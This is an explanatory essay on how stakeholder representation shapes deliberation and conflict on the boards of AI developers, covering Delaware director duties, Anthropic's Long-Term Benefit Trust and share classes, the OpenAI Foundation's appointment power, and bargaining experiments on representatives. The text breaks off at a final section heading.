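# How stakeholder representation affects deliberation and conflict on the boards of AI developers

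## What does it mean for a board member to represent someone?

Stakeholder representation on a corporate board means filling seats with people whom particular groups have chosen, or whom others expect to speak for those groups. A member's constituency is the group they represent, which may be a set of investors, the founders, the workforce, or a body charged with protecting the public. Some developers of advanced AI have such boards. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company. Some proposals would also add directors elected by employees.

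People want seats for stakeholder representatives on the boards of AI developers mainly because these companies' decisions affect many people who own none of their shares. The worry is that members who represent a group will bargain when they should be deliberating. How serious that worry is depends first on what a director's job is.

### What a board decides

Both companies are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board either manages a corporation's business or directs the people who do. In practice, it nearly always directs others, because directors work part-time. *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors* (Laster and Zeberkiewicz, 2014) explains that directors mostly appoint the senior officers, approve long-term goals and plans, and monitor the company's performance. Mergers, sales of substantially all the assets, and changes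 to the certificate of incorporation (usually called the charter) must go to the board. The board also chooses the chief executive. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018) describes a case in which Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, held that stockholders could not dismiss a chief executive themselves.

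These provisions do not require the board to consider the release of an AI model. Directors may take up the question or leave it to management, so a board seat gives a constituency a say over releases only if the board considers them.

Stockholders elect the directors, and the charter may let the holders of one class of stock elect one or more directors of their own. This is a common legal basis for giving a constituency a board seat. Employees as such get no vote under these rules, so an employee-elected director requires a workaround, such as a special class of shares that someone holds on their behalf.

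Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five can meet and three of the five can bind the company, but the other four must have had a proper chance to attend. Every director, whoever chose them, has a right to notice of meetings, to be heard and to the information the job requires. The board can act without meeting only if every director consents in writing.

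An advisory panel does not have a director's powers. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, but only directors may sit on the committees that exercise the board's powers. If a panel of safety researchers recommends delaying a model, the board can therefore release it anyway. Board observers can attend meetings and may influence the discussion, but they have no vote.

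### Delegates and trustees

The classic dispute about what representatives owe the people who chose them comes from parliaments. In November 1774 Edmund Burke had just won a seat for Bristol, and his fellow member had told voters that he should be bound by their instructions. Burke disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, arguing that a member should give constituents' wishes great weight and put their interests before his own, but owes them his judgement as well as his effort. His practical objection was that binding instructions settle the matter before discussion starts and leave the decision to people who never hear the arguments. He said Parliament was not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests".

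A delegate, then, is a member who votes as the constituency wishes. A trustee-style member uses their own judgement for the whole organisation, whoever chose them. (The term has nothing to do with being a trustee of Anthropic's trust.)

Suppose the employees of an AI developer elect one of its directors. The board has to decide whether to delay a new model by six months for further testing. The delay would eliminate 300 jobs, and in a staff poll most employees oppose it. A delegate votes against the delay. If the test results in the board papers are much worse than the staff knew, the delegate either votes against it anyway or asks the staff again, which may be impossible if the results are confidential. A trustee-style member treats the poll as good evidence of the harm the delay would do, reads the results, and votes for the delay if it seems best for the company as a whole.

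Real board members do not divide neatly into delegates and trustees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld separates whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement they rely on, and how much the threat of losing office influences them. The employees' director might aim only at the employees' good and still vote for the delay, because they have concluded that a disastrous release would destroy more than 300 jobs. A trustee-style director who thinks the extra tests are pointless will vote the same way as a delegate. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish delegates from trustees by their voting records alone.

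Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book is the usual starting point on the subject, thought both sides were partly right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that a representative must really act, but that the constituents must also in some sense be acting through them, so a serious and lasting conflict between the two means that something has gone wrong. Jane Mansbridge, whose work the same entry discusses, says constituents can either monitor a representative and threaten punishment, or take more care at the start to choose someone who already shares their aims and then expect that person to explain their decisions. The employees' director who votes for the delay would owe the staff an explanation, as far as confidentiality allows.

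### Choosing, removing and owing a duty

Who chose a director, who can remove them, and to whom they owe a legal duty are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A dispute at Footprint International shows how much the answers can differ. Four investors had designated six of its ten directors, and the holders of its Class A stock also had a director. In 2023 the board approved an investment round that moved the Class A holders to nearly last in line for repayment. By the company's own figures, a deal valuing it at $1.2 billion would repay every other class in full but return only 4% of the Class A holders' original investment.

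In *Guilbeau v. Footprint*, Class A holders sued, alleging that their own director had voted for the transactions. They argued that it would be absurd for that director to serve anybody else's interests. The judge disagreed, in an opinion that the Delaware Courts published in April 2026. Every director owes a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and not for themselves or whoever nominated them. Directors owe that duty to the company and to its stockholders as a whole. A further duty to the Class A holders alone would have required the director to serve two sets of interests that could easily diverge. The opinion also quotes American Bar Association guidance that applies the same rule to a director elected at a union's request, which is about as close as the sources of Delaware law come to addressing an employee-elected seat.

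Laster and Zeberkiewicz trace the reasoning behind the rule to a 1915 case, in which the court held that directors may not vote by proxy because each is entitled to hear the others' judgement. A director who has promised a vote to a constituency has given away the judgement that colleagues are entitled to hear. J. Travis Laster was also the judge in *Guilbeau*, so the article and the opinion are hardly independent, but the opinion rests on precedents going back to at least 1987. The legal scholar Simone Sepe, whom the opinion cites, would let companies opt out of the rule and appoint directors who may openly favour their sponsors.

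Foley & Lardner's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int'l Holdco, Inc* (2026) reports that Laster still allowed the Class A holders to pursue some claims that directors had breached their general fiduciary duties. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, warns that recent Delaware opinions expose designated directors, and the stockholders who appoint them, to personal liability.

The law requires a director to serve everyone, but the constituency that elected the director holds the power of dismissal. When a class of stock elects a director, the holders of that class can generally remove that director without giving a reason, but fellow directors cannot, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. Burke faced the same difficulty. The editor's introduction to *Mr. Edmund Burke’s Speech to the Electors of Bristol* recounts that by 1780 he had annoyed his voters so much that he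 withdrew from the election and took a safe seat from a patron. A seat can also be abolished, as when Footprint's investors amended their agreement to eliminate the Class A director. The court found that they were entitled to do so.

Courts have also given constituencies some access to board information. Gelter and Helleringer quote a 2013 ruling, also by Laster, that a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director who represents it on the board. They doubt whether the ruling fits the earlier cases.

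Directors do not necessarily do what their sponsors want. When the industrial gas company Air Products was trying to buy its rival Airgas against the wishes of the Airgas board, it got three of its own nominees elected to that board. According to the court's account, which Laster and Zeberkiewicz quote, the three questioned the other directors, went through the numbers, and asked for and got outside lawyers and another financial adviser. They then agreed with the rest of the board that Air Products' offer was too low. This is how Burke's model is meant to work, although one famous case is little evidence of how often it does.

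### What a public benefit corporation changes

According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider employees or the public only so far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests. On such a board, even a director who cares a lot about safety has to defend the six-month delay as ultimately good for stockholders.

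Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware introduced in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. Every director must therefore consider jobs and public safety in their own right, and a director elected by employees must also weigh the stockholders' financial interests.

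The duty is hard to enforce. Directors owe it to the corporation and its stockholders, and the statute expressly excludes any duty to affected people as such. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue to enforce it. A director's balancing decision satisfies the duty if it is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Directors’ duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence* (Ahern, 2026), which studies companies that adopt AI, not those that develop it, finds that employees in common-law countries can very rarely enforce the duty to act in the company's best interests.

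The first court ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors came on 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students. Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* reports that the court freed PBC directors from the usual duty to get the highest price when control of the company changes hands, and dismissed all the claims because the directors had met the statutory test. A PBC board that delayed an AI model at some cost to its stockholders would probably get similar protection, but nobody has tested that.

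Employee directors may not always qualify as "disinterested." Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Cram-Down Financing and Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that, in a ruling on the Footprint financing, the court counted an officer who sat on the board as conflicted because his job depended on the deal. If the employees' director is among the 300 who would lose their jobs, a court might well reason the same way, and the protection would not apply to the vote that employees care about most.

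### Deliberation, conflict and deadlock

Deliberation is the exchange of information and reasons before a decision, among people it might persuade. The best sign of it is a change in directors' positions or proposals. A researcher could ask directors for their positions when the board papers go out and again before the vote, or check the minutes for proposals that changed under questioning. The three Airgas directors left evidence of such a change.

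Task conflict is disagreement about what the group should decide or do, as when eight directors want the six-month delay and the employees' director does not. Split votes, written dissents and rival proposals reveal task conflict, but a unanimous vote does not rule it out, because the directors may have argued beforehand. Task conflict is not bad in itself, and a board without any is probably not doing much.

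Relationship conflict is personal friction and distrust between members. It rarely gets into the minutes, so researchers mostly have to ask directors about it in interviews or confidential surveys. Behaviour can also be a sign of it, such as sending notice late to one member or leaving someone out of management briefings. Laster and Zeberkiewicz point to another sign, which psychologists call reactive devaluation, the habit of rating an idea lower because an opponent suggested it. If the board rejects a plan for a shorter delay when the employees' director proposes it, then passes the same plan a month later when the chair does, it probably objected to the director rather than the plan.

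Polarisation is the movement of members or subgroups towards more extreme and more distant positions, so detecting it requires measuring those positions at least twice. Suppose that before a meeting the employees' director would accept a delay of two months and a public-interest member wants six. They already disagree, but they have polarised only if they leave the meeting further apart, for example at zero and twelve months.

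A board is deadlocked when it fails to adopt a change that most members prefer to the status quo, because some members can block it. This cannot happen under simple majority voting with everyone present. It requires a veto, a boycott that breaks the quorum, or a supermajority rule, which sets a voting threshold higher than a simple majority. If a nine-member board needs a two-thirds majority, or six votes, to delay a scheduled release, four opponents can defeat five supporters. A four-to-four tie is not a deadlock in this sense, since no majority wants the change. Identifying deadlocks requires knowing members' preferences as well as their votes, because boards seldom vote on proposals they know will fail.

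### The case for representation and the case against

The simplest argument for putting representatives on a board is that they bring information. An employee may know that a team skipped some of its safety tests, which the chief executive may not have mentioned. Representation can also make decisions more legitimate, because people accept them more readily when someone they trust took part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorist Melissa Williams argues that when a group has good historical reasons for distrust, having its own members in the room can partly restore trust. Representatives may also monitor management more closely. Laster and Zeberkiewicz note that directors who represent large investors often have a stronger financial motive to do so than ordinary outside directors. An employee director would have different motives and perhaps better sources of information.

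The same paper acknowledges the friction, noting that "one person's monitoring is another's harassment". More questions and consultation take time, which matters when a release is weeks away. Burke raised a deeper objection, that members with fixed instructions will trade votes and treat the result as a decision. The employees' director might back a release she thinks unsafe in return for a promise of no redundancies, and the board would finish its agenda without judging the test results.

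But Burke's argument assumes that Parliament has "one interest, that of the whole". Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, observes that Burke treated interests as objective facts, which suitable people could discover by reasoning together. An ordinary company comes fairly close to this, since its directors all pursue value for the stockholders. The directors of a PBC must balance three interests, and the statute gives them no formula for doing so. They could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about how many jobs a safer release is worth.

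## Who sits on the boards of AI developers, and who chose them?

How the directors of a public benefit corporation strike that balance depends a lot on who they are. At the leading AI developers, founders, a trust and a nonprofit control most board appointments. Investors have less say than their investments would suggest, and employees have hardly any.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the directors through a single Class T share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That share carries no right to profits and generally no vote on anything else. Stockholders elect the other three.

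Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people. Most trusts benefit particular people, but the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this one is a "purpose trust", whose trustees pursue a stated aim. The trustees choose their own successors and get advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business.

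The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out. It can only elect directors who might do so, and remove directors it has elected.

The trust gained its majority in stages. When it began in 2023, it elected one of five directors, and it was due to elect two and then three. A forum post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quotes the charter, which set the deadline for the last step at 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The trust appointed Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The Los Angeles Times article *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (May 2025) listed the other three directors as Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi,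 an investor.

Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, has reconstructed the changes that followed. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, joined the board in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April. Anthropic then announced that the trust had appointed a majority of the directors. Kreps left in May, and by Kingston's count the trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors and the stockholders had chosen the other three. Kingston had trouble working out which directors the trust had appointed, because Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell.

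The trust's membership has changed too. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, and the other members Kingston could identify were Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but saw less expertise in keeping control of AI systems. The trust elects a majority of the board "for the public", but these three people decide what that means when they pick directors.

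### The founders' share

Stockholders vote to fill the three remaining seats, but the founders can decide the result. Their company, Founder LLC, owns the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, including these elections. Public investors hold Class A shares with one vote each.

The Class F share's voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1% however many Class A shares the company issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Selling more stock to the public therefore does not dilute the founders' control.

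Founder LLC has seven members, all founders, with one vote each, and a majority normally decides how to cast the Class F vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them can control it. The Amodeis are two of the seven, so they need the support of two other founders to keep their board seats. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, subject to a quorum. If they disagree, public investors could therefore decide the outcome.

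The founders also own Class A shares, which each can vote separately. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the listing. If all seven agreed, they would cast just over 61% of the votes.

The arrangement can end if too few founders remain eligible. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a founder can lose membership by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

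Class A holders would then elect three directors without Anthropic's founders outvoting them. The trust would keep its four seats as long as the Class T share existed. But investors could not replace their three directors all at once. KSL reports that the board would split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove members of a staggered board like this only for cause.

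### What employees and business partners can vote on

Anthropic has created a separate class of stock for employees, Class E, but its holders elect no one to the board. The shares have no economic value and carry votes on a few special matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company planned to use them to break ties on some corporate issues.

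Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each has pledged to charity, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the registration statement for the listing. An early engineer who pledged 100,000 shares would have roughly a hundred times the votes of a newer colleague who pledged 1,000, and someone who pledged nothing would have few votes or none. A workforce worried about redundancies could not use Class E to put a spokesperson on the board, and the class disappears when the founders' Class F share does.

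Class E does matter in one respect, because on thezvi's reading the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees may therefore one day have to choose between the founders and the trust. Employees who own Class A shares can vote them like any other investor, but in director elections they face the same 50.1% block.

Strategic partners have even less voting influence. They hold Class N shares, which have full economic value but vote only when the law requires it, such as on a charter amendment that would specifically harm that class. Amazon and Google both receive Class N shares, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s playbook* puts their combined stake at about 28.4% of the company. Nvidia and Microsoft were among the technology companies that bought Class N shares at the listing. If a partner sells to an unrelated buyer, the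 shares generally convert to Class A, which gives the buyer voting rights.

These companies may well influence Anthropic as suppliers of computing power. They simply cannot do it by electing a director.

### The investor who stayed

One investor does sit on Anthropic's board. Yasmin Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, the venture capital firm that led a $450 million investment in the company in May 2023. *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi*, a Romanian profile from HotNews.ro, says she received her seat as part of that investment. Venture capital firms usually get board seats this way. Kingston still counted her among the stockholders' directors in 2026.

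Razavi appears to have moved into one of the trust's seats at the listing. According to the draft filing that The Straits Times describes, Class A and Class F holders will elect the two Amodeis and one director whom the company had not yet named, and the trust will elect the remaining four. The only other directors named in the prospectus are Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Razavi, so Razavi must hold the fourth trust seat unless someone else has joined the board. None of the reports says so outright, though the blogger thezvi calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others, which might refer to hers.

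If that is right, investors no longer control the board seat they had in 2023. The investor is still on the board, but the trust, not Spark, can remove her. That makes it harder for Spark to punish her through the board for voting against its wishes. She still works for Spark, though, and her career there presumably depends on its returns.

The trust's majority includes Razavi, a venture capitalist whose firm, Spark, owns a large stake in Anthropic. HotNews.ro cites a Financial Times estimate that the stake is worth around $11 billion. Razavi holds no Anthropic shares in her own name and formally disclaims ownership of those held by Spark's funds. However, partners in such funds normally share in the profits, so she may still gain financially from the stake.

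The other trust-elected directors have direct stakes, which is allowed because the requirement that trustees be financially disinterested does not extend to the directors they elect. Hastings and Liddell each hold 9,410 shares through restricted stock units (shares that a company delivers later, usually as pay), worth about $780,000 at the offer price of $83. Narasimhan's 176,050 shares were worth about $14.6 million. A charitable fund that Hastings set up was considering buying up to $300 million of stock, and Liddell and his wife were considering buying up to $3 million.

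These sums give every director on the trust's side of the board a stake in the share price, but they are tiny next to the founders' holdings. Each of the Amodeis kept shares and share awards worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity.

### A majority of one

When all seven seats on Anthropic's board are filled, the four directors elected by the trust can outvote the other three only if all four vote together. Suppose the board votes on delaying a model by six months. If every director sides with whoever elected them, the delay passes by 4 votes to 3. If one of the trust's directors changes sides, it fails by 4 votes to 3.

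A vacancy in the seventh seat makes a tied vote possible. Business Standard reported one vacancy in September 2026, and the prospectus figures still covered only six directors. With six present, the trust's directors would win 4 to 2. If one of them changed sides, the vote would tie 3–3. A tied motion fails, so the release would go ahead as planned.

If the Amodeis wanted the six-member board to approve something that all four of the trust's directors initially opposed, they would need to persuade two of them. Once the founders filled the seventh seat with an ally, the Amodeis would need to persuade only one.

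Four directors are a quorum on a board of seven, so the trust's four directors could meet without the three elected by stockholders, but those three could not meet on their own. If all seven seats were filled and one of the trust's directors missed a vote, the sides would tie three to three.

All of this assumes that directors vote in blocs, although they have a legal duty not to do so automatically. Liddell might agree with the Amodeis about the delay, and the founders' third director might agree with the trust. The count shows how little disagreement among the trust's directors would remove their majority, but not how often they disagree.

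The trust can replace a director whose vote it dislikes, but usually too late to affect that decision, unless it was one the trust had advance notice of. The threat of replacement might work better, but a director who expects to lose the seat over one vote is closer to being a delegate who votes as the trust wants.

Directors from both sides also sit on the board's committees. Narasimhan and Liddell, both the trust's directors, make up the safety and risk committee. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on the nominating and corporate governance committee, the kind of committee that normally looks for new directors. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors for that job, KSL explains, but exempts companies controlled by a single holder. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, so Amodei can serve on the committee.

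### OpenAI's two boards

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company that develops ChatGPT, and can remove any of them. OpenAI agreed to this arrangement in a memorandum with California's attorney general in October 2025. Investors have no right to choose directors. This includes Microsoft, which held about 27% of the company after the restructuring that month, slightly more than the Foundation's 26%.

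The Foundation's board chooses its own members. When the new structure began, all but one of them also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The two boards have different legal duties, but mostly the same people carry them out. If the Foundation wanted to remove a company director for neglecting safety, that director would probably also sit on the Foundation's board, as would most of the other company directors.

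The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the Foundation's safety and security committee. He could attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receive its information. Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring, obtained a commitment that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board.

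As an observer on the company's board, Kolter could argue against a release but not vote on it. He also sat on the Foundation's board, where he could vote on whether the directors who approved it should keep their seats. Most of the other votes on the Foundation's board belonged to the company's directors.

Microsoft also took a non-voting observer seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit after the crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.

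*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, as summarised on EIN Presswire, groups OpenAI and Anthropic together. It argues that both companies raise billions from investors and then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice. The only earlier example it identifies is the independent directors whom Unilever accepted when it bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. It objects that nobody can hold such guardians to account, because they answer to no investors and have none of their own money at stake. One reply is that guardians who answered to investors would be of little use when safety costs money. But the guardians are not accountable to the public they are supposed to protect either, since nobody outside Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation votes for them.

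Anthropic's trustees elect other people to the company's board, whereas the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit mostly appointed themselves. OpenAI's directors therefore know much more than Anthropic's trustees about what happens on the company's board, but they are badly placed to judge it from outside.

### Google, Meta, SpaceX and Mistral

The other large developers have more conventional boards, and founders' votes matter most at the American ones. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* puts Mark Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes at about 60%, which lets him decide who fills every board seat. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held about half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, also has two classes of shares, which give Elon Musk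 far more voting power than an ordinary investor.

Mistral, a privately owned French company, can set most of its appointment rules in its articles of association. When ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, invested €1.3 billion in September 2025, it got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. The role is advisory, so ASML can regularly give Mistral its views but did not gain a vote on a board of directors.

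| Company and seats | Who elects the directors | Who can remove them | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and apparently Razavi | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust | Modest shareholdings for the first three; Razavi's firm has a large stake |
| Anthropic: Dario and Daniela Amodei | Class A and Class F holders, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands | The same holders | Nearly $20 billion each at the offer price |
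| Anthropic: seventh seat | Class A and Class F holders | The same holders | Depends on who fills it |
| OpenAI Group: all seats | OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | The Foundation held about 26% in October 2025; directors' own stakes are less clear |
| Alphabet: all seats | Stockholders, with about half the votes in the hands of Page and Brin | Stockholders | Founders have large stakes; outside directors get part of their pay in shares |
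| Meta: all seats | Stockholders, with about 60% of the votes in Zuckerberg's hands | Stockholders | Zuckerberg has a large stake; outside directors get part of their pay in shares |
| SpaceX: all seats | Stockholders, with extra votes for Musk | Depends on the charter and share class | Musk has a large stake |
| Mistral: all seats | Depends on its articles of association | Depends on its articles of association | Founders and investors own the company |

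### Are any of these directors delegates?

Different bodies choose Anthropic's directors, but the published rules give none of them the power to tell a director how to vote. Libnanews reports that the prospectus gives the trust the job of appointing and advising, and leaves running the company to the directors. The trust also has no members to poll, so Hastings has no group to consult about a delay, whereas an employees' director could ask the staff.

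The Amodeis belong to the group that elects them, so they do not need instructions from it. As founders, they vote on whether to keep their own board seats. The overlap at OpenAI works in a similar way. When the same people appoint directors and serve as directors, the distinction between a delegate and a trustee-style member matters little. Such directors have strong views and little risk of losing their seats.

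At least until the listing, Razavi came closest to representing a constituency in the usual sense, though she owed her fiduciary duty to the company and not to Spark.

The published rules cannot settle how independently directors think, because a director can follow a sponsor's wishes without receiving an order. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* predicted in 2023 that the trust's directors would not easily forget who had nominated them, or why. The same must be true at Meta, where a director who wants another term has good reason to stay in Zuckerberg's favor. Directors may defer more on a board where one man can replace them all than on one with three or four competing sponsors, even though the board with one sponsor will look more united. It is therefore fair to say that these boards have few formally instructed delegates, but that is weaker evidence of how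 independently their members think.

None of the appointment rules described here provides for a director elected by employees, though Mistral's rules are the hardest to judge from outside. The organisers of the November 2018 staff walkout at Google asked for an employee representative on the board but did not get one.

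## Does answering to a constituency make members less willing to compromise?

If the Google organisers had won their seat, whoever filled it would have had to seek re-election by the staff. Since the 1960s, psychologists have run bargaining experiments in which people in roughly that position negotiate for a group that will judge them afterwards. On average, these negotiators concede modestly less than people who negotiate for themselves, but in some conditions they concede more.

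### Why representatives act tough

The usual explanation is that members expect their constituents to judge them, so they take a harder line than they privately hold. For example, a board might be considering a six-month delay that would cost 300 jobs. The employees' director expects the staff to judge how she handles it. She does not know exactly what they would accept, but guesses that they want her to fight. At the meeting she opposes any delay, although she could privately accept two months. The other directors see that she is not making concessions and stop offering their own.

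A representative has to watch two groups at once. In *Boundary role conflict*, Druckman distinguishes between monitoring the other side for signs that its position is shifting and monitoring one's own side for signs of what it wants.

When constituents have not said what they want, representatives tend to assume they want a competitive approach. Gelfand and Realo (1999), in *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*, review the early evidence, including an experiment by Gruder in which representatives thought their constituents cared much more about winning than the representatives themselves did. Benton and Druckman tested this more directly in an experiment from the early 1970s. Some negotiators bargained for themselves, while others answered to a group that could divide the winnings. Some of these representatives were told to cooperate, some were told to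 compete, and the rest received no instructions. Those without instructions behaved much like those told to compete, setting competitive goals and turning down more offers.

Gelfand and Realo also describe a 1978 experiment by Adelberg and Batson, in which accountable representatives tended to favour a way of allocating resources that they thought their constituents would like over one that would have helped them more. The employees' director might likewise hold out for no delay when the staff would do better with a longer delay and generous severance pay.

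In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) separated people's guesses about what their own side wants from the pressure to act on those guesses. They had 236 female students play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both compete than if both cooperate. Some students played as individuals, and others played for a three-person group against a member of another group. Some expected to meet the people on their own side afterwards to discuss their choices, and the rest expected to leave separately and stay anonymous.

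Group members who expected to meet their teammates competed 50% of the time, against 26% for those who expected to stay anonymous. Individuals competed about 15% of the time either way. Group members were about equally likely to think their teammates wanted them to compete whether or not they expected a meeting, but that belief clearly predicted their choices only when they did. The students reported their beliefs after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

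People also seem to assume that someone will judge them even when nobody mentions it. *Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (2022) includes an online experiment in which 319 people played a lawyer negotiating a patent licence fee for a client. Those who read that pleasing the client was important would accept about the same minimum fee as those who read nothing about it. Only those who read that the client's opinion would not affect their pay or their firm's reputation would accept a lower minimum. Theirs was about $110,000 lower, on a range of $2 million, and their opening counteroffers did not differ significantly. This suggests that representatives become slightly more flexible when their constituency cannot punish them.

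### How large is the effect?

*Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1993) pooled 25 years of published bargaining experiments, with 70 comparisons of how far negotiators yielded. Representing a group instead of oneself had an average effect of .24, expressed as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

In a group of 100 representatives and 100 individuals bargaining for themselves, a correlation of .24 corresponds to about 62 representatives and 38 individuals in the less yielding half. That is a real difference, but many representatives are still more flexible than many individuals.

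Other features of a negotiation mattered more. Having an audience had an effect of .28. Preparing a strategy beforehand, usually with one's own group, had an effect of .39 compared with studying the issues. Whether negotiators took a competitive or cooperative approach also had an effect of .39. Constituents can influence that approach, and in Benton and Druckman's experiment, having competitive rather than cooperative constituents had an effect of .26. Druckman was arguing against the psychologists Blake and Mouton, who had attributed representatives' toughness to group loyalty. He pointed out that representatives in Blake and Mouton's experiments had often prepared strategies together as well, so loyalty alone could not explain their toughness.

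Druckman's audience figure covers several kinds of observation. In a 1986 experiment by Pruitt and colleagues, surveillance by constituents had effects of .28 and .29, about the same as the average. The largest effect, .39, came from a 1970 experiment by Brown in which people described embarrassing feelings in front of an audience, a situation quite different from a board meeting. Gelfand and Realo report that in a 1981 experiment by Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer, negotiators who had to answer to constituents made more threats, committed themselves to positions more often, tried harder to dominate and reached worse deals.

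The effects behind the average of .24 vary widely. The largest effect of representing a group, .53, came from a very small experiment in which children divided resources. In an experiment with adults whose representatives did not answer to any superiors, the effect was almost zero (.05). In a 1984 experiment by Ben-Yoav and Pruitt, the effect was −.46, meaning that the representatives yielded more than people bargaining for themselves. Druckman's explanation is that they had approached the task cooperatively and gave ground to get a settlement. Without that result, the average would be .30.

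Druckman compared the experiments with the strongest and weakest effects and suggests that representing a group matters most when teammates are in the room, the representative answers to superiors, no obvious solution is available, and the representative approaches the task competitively. Because he made this comparison after the fact, these are plausible hypotheses, not tested results.

### A few hawks can be enough

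Real constituencies disagree among themselves. Some employees would want their director to fight the delay whatever the consequences, and others would want her to compromise. Steinel and colleagues studied this in *When constituencies speak in multiple tongues* (2009). Participants negotiated as sellers for a group of "hawks", who urged toughness, and "doves", who urged cooperation. In three experiments, a minority of hawks was enough to make the representatives competitive. They became more conciliatory only when every constituent was a dove.

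Representatives behaved the same whether their constituents would decide on the deal by majority vote or unanimously. If they had simply been counting votes, they could safely have ignored the hawks under majority rule. Steinel and colleagues conclude that representatives give hawkish messages more weight than dovish ones. An employees' director who receives a few furious messages may therefore take a harder line than most of the staff want.

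The hawks' status also matters. Aaldering and De Dreu (2012), in *Why hawks fly higher than doves*, varied the status of the minority in a constituency. Representatives with a mostly dovish constituency reached better agreements than those with a mostly hawkish one, but only if the hawkish minority had low status. At an AI developer, the high-status minority might be a few senior researchers, who could as easily be hawkish about safety as about jobs.

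*Negotiating as a Group Representative*, a review of this research, adds that hawks have less influence over representatives whom experimenters have primed to think about other people's interests. This finding is a little hard to reconcile with the 2009 experiments, in which it made no difference whether representatives were generally selfish or considerate. A reminder just before the meeting may affect representatives more than their general disposition does.

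### Does the other side answer in kind?

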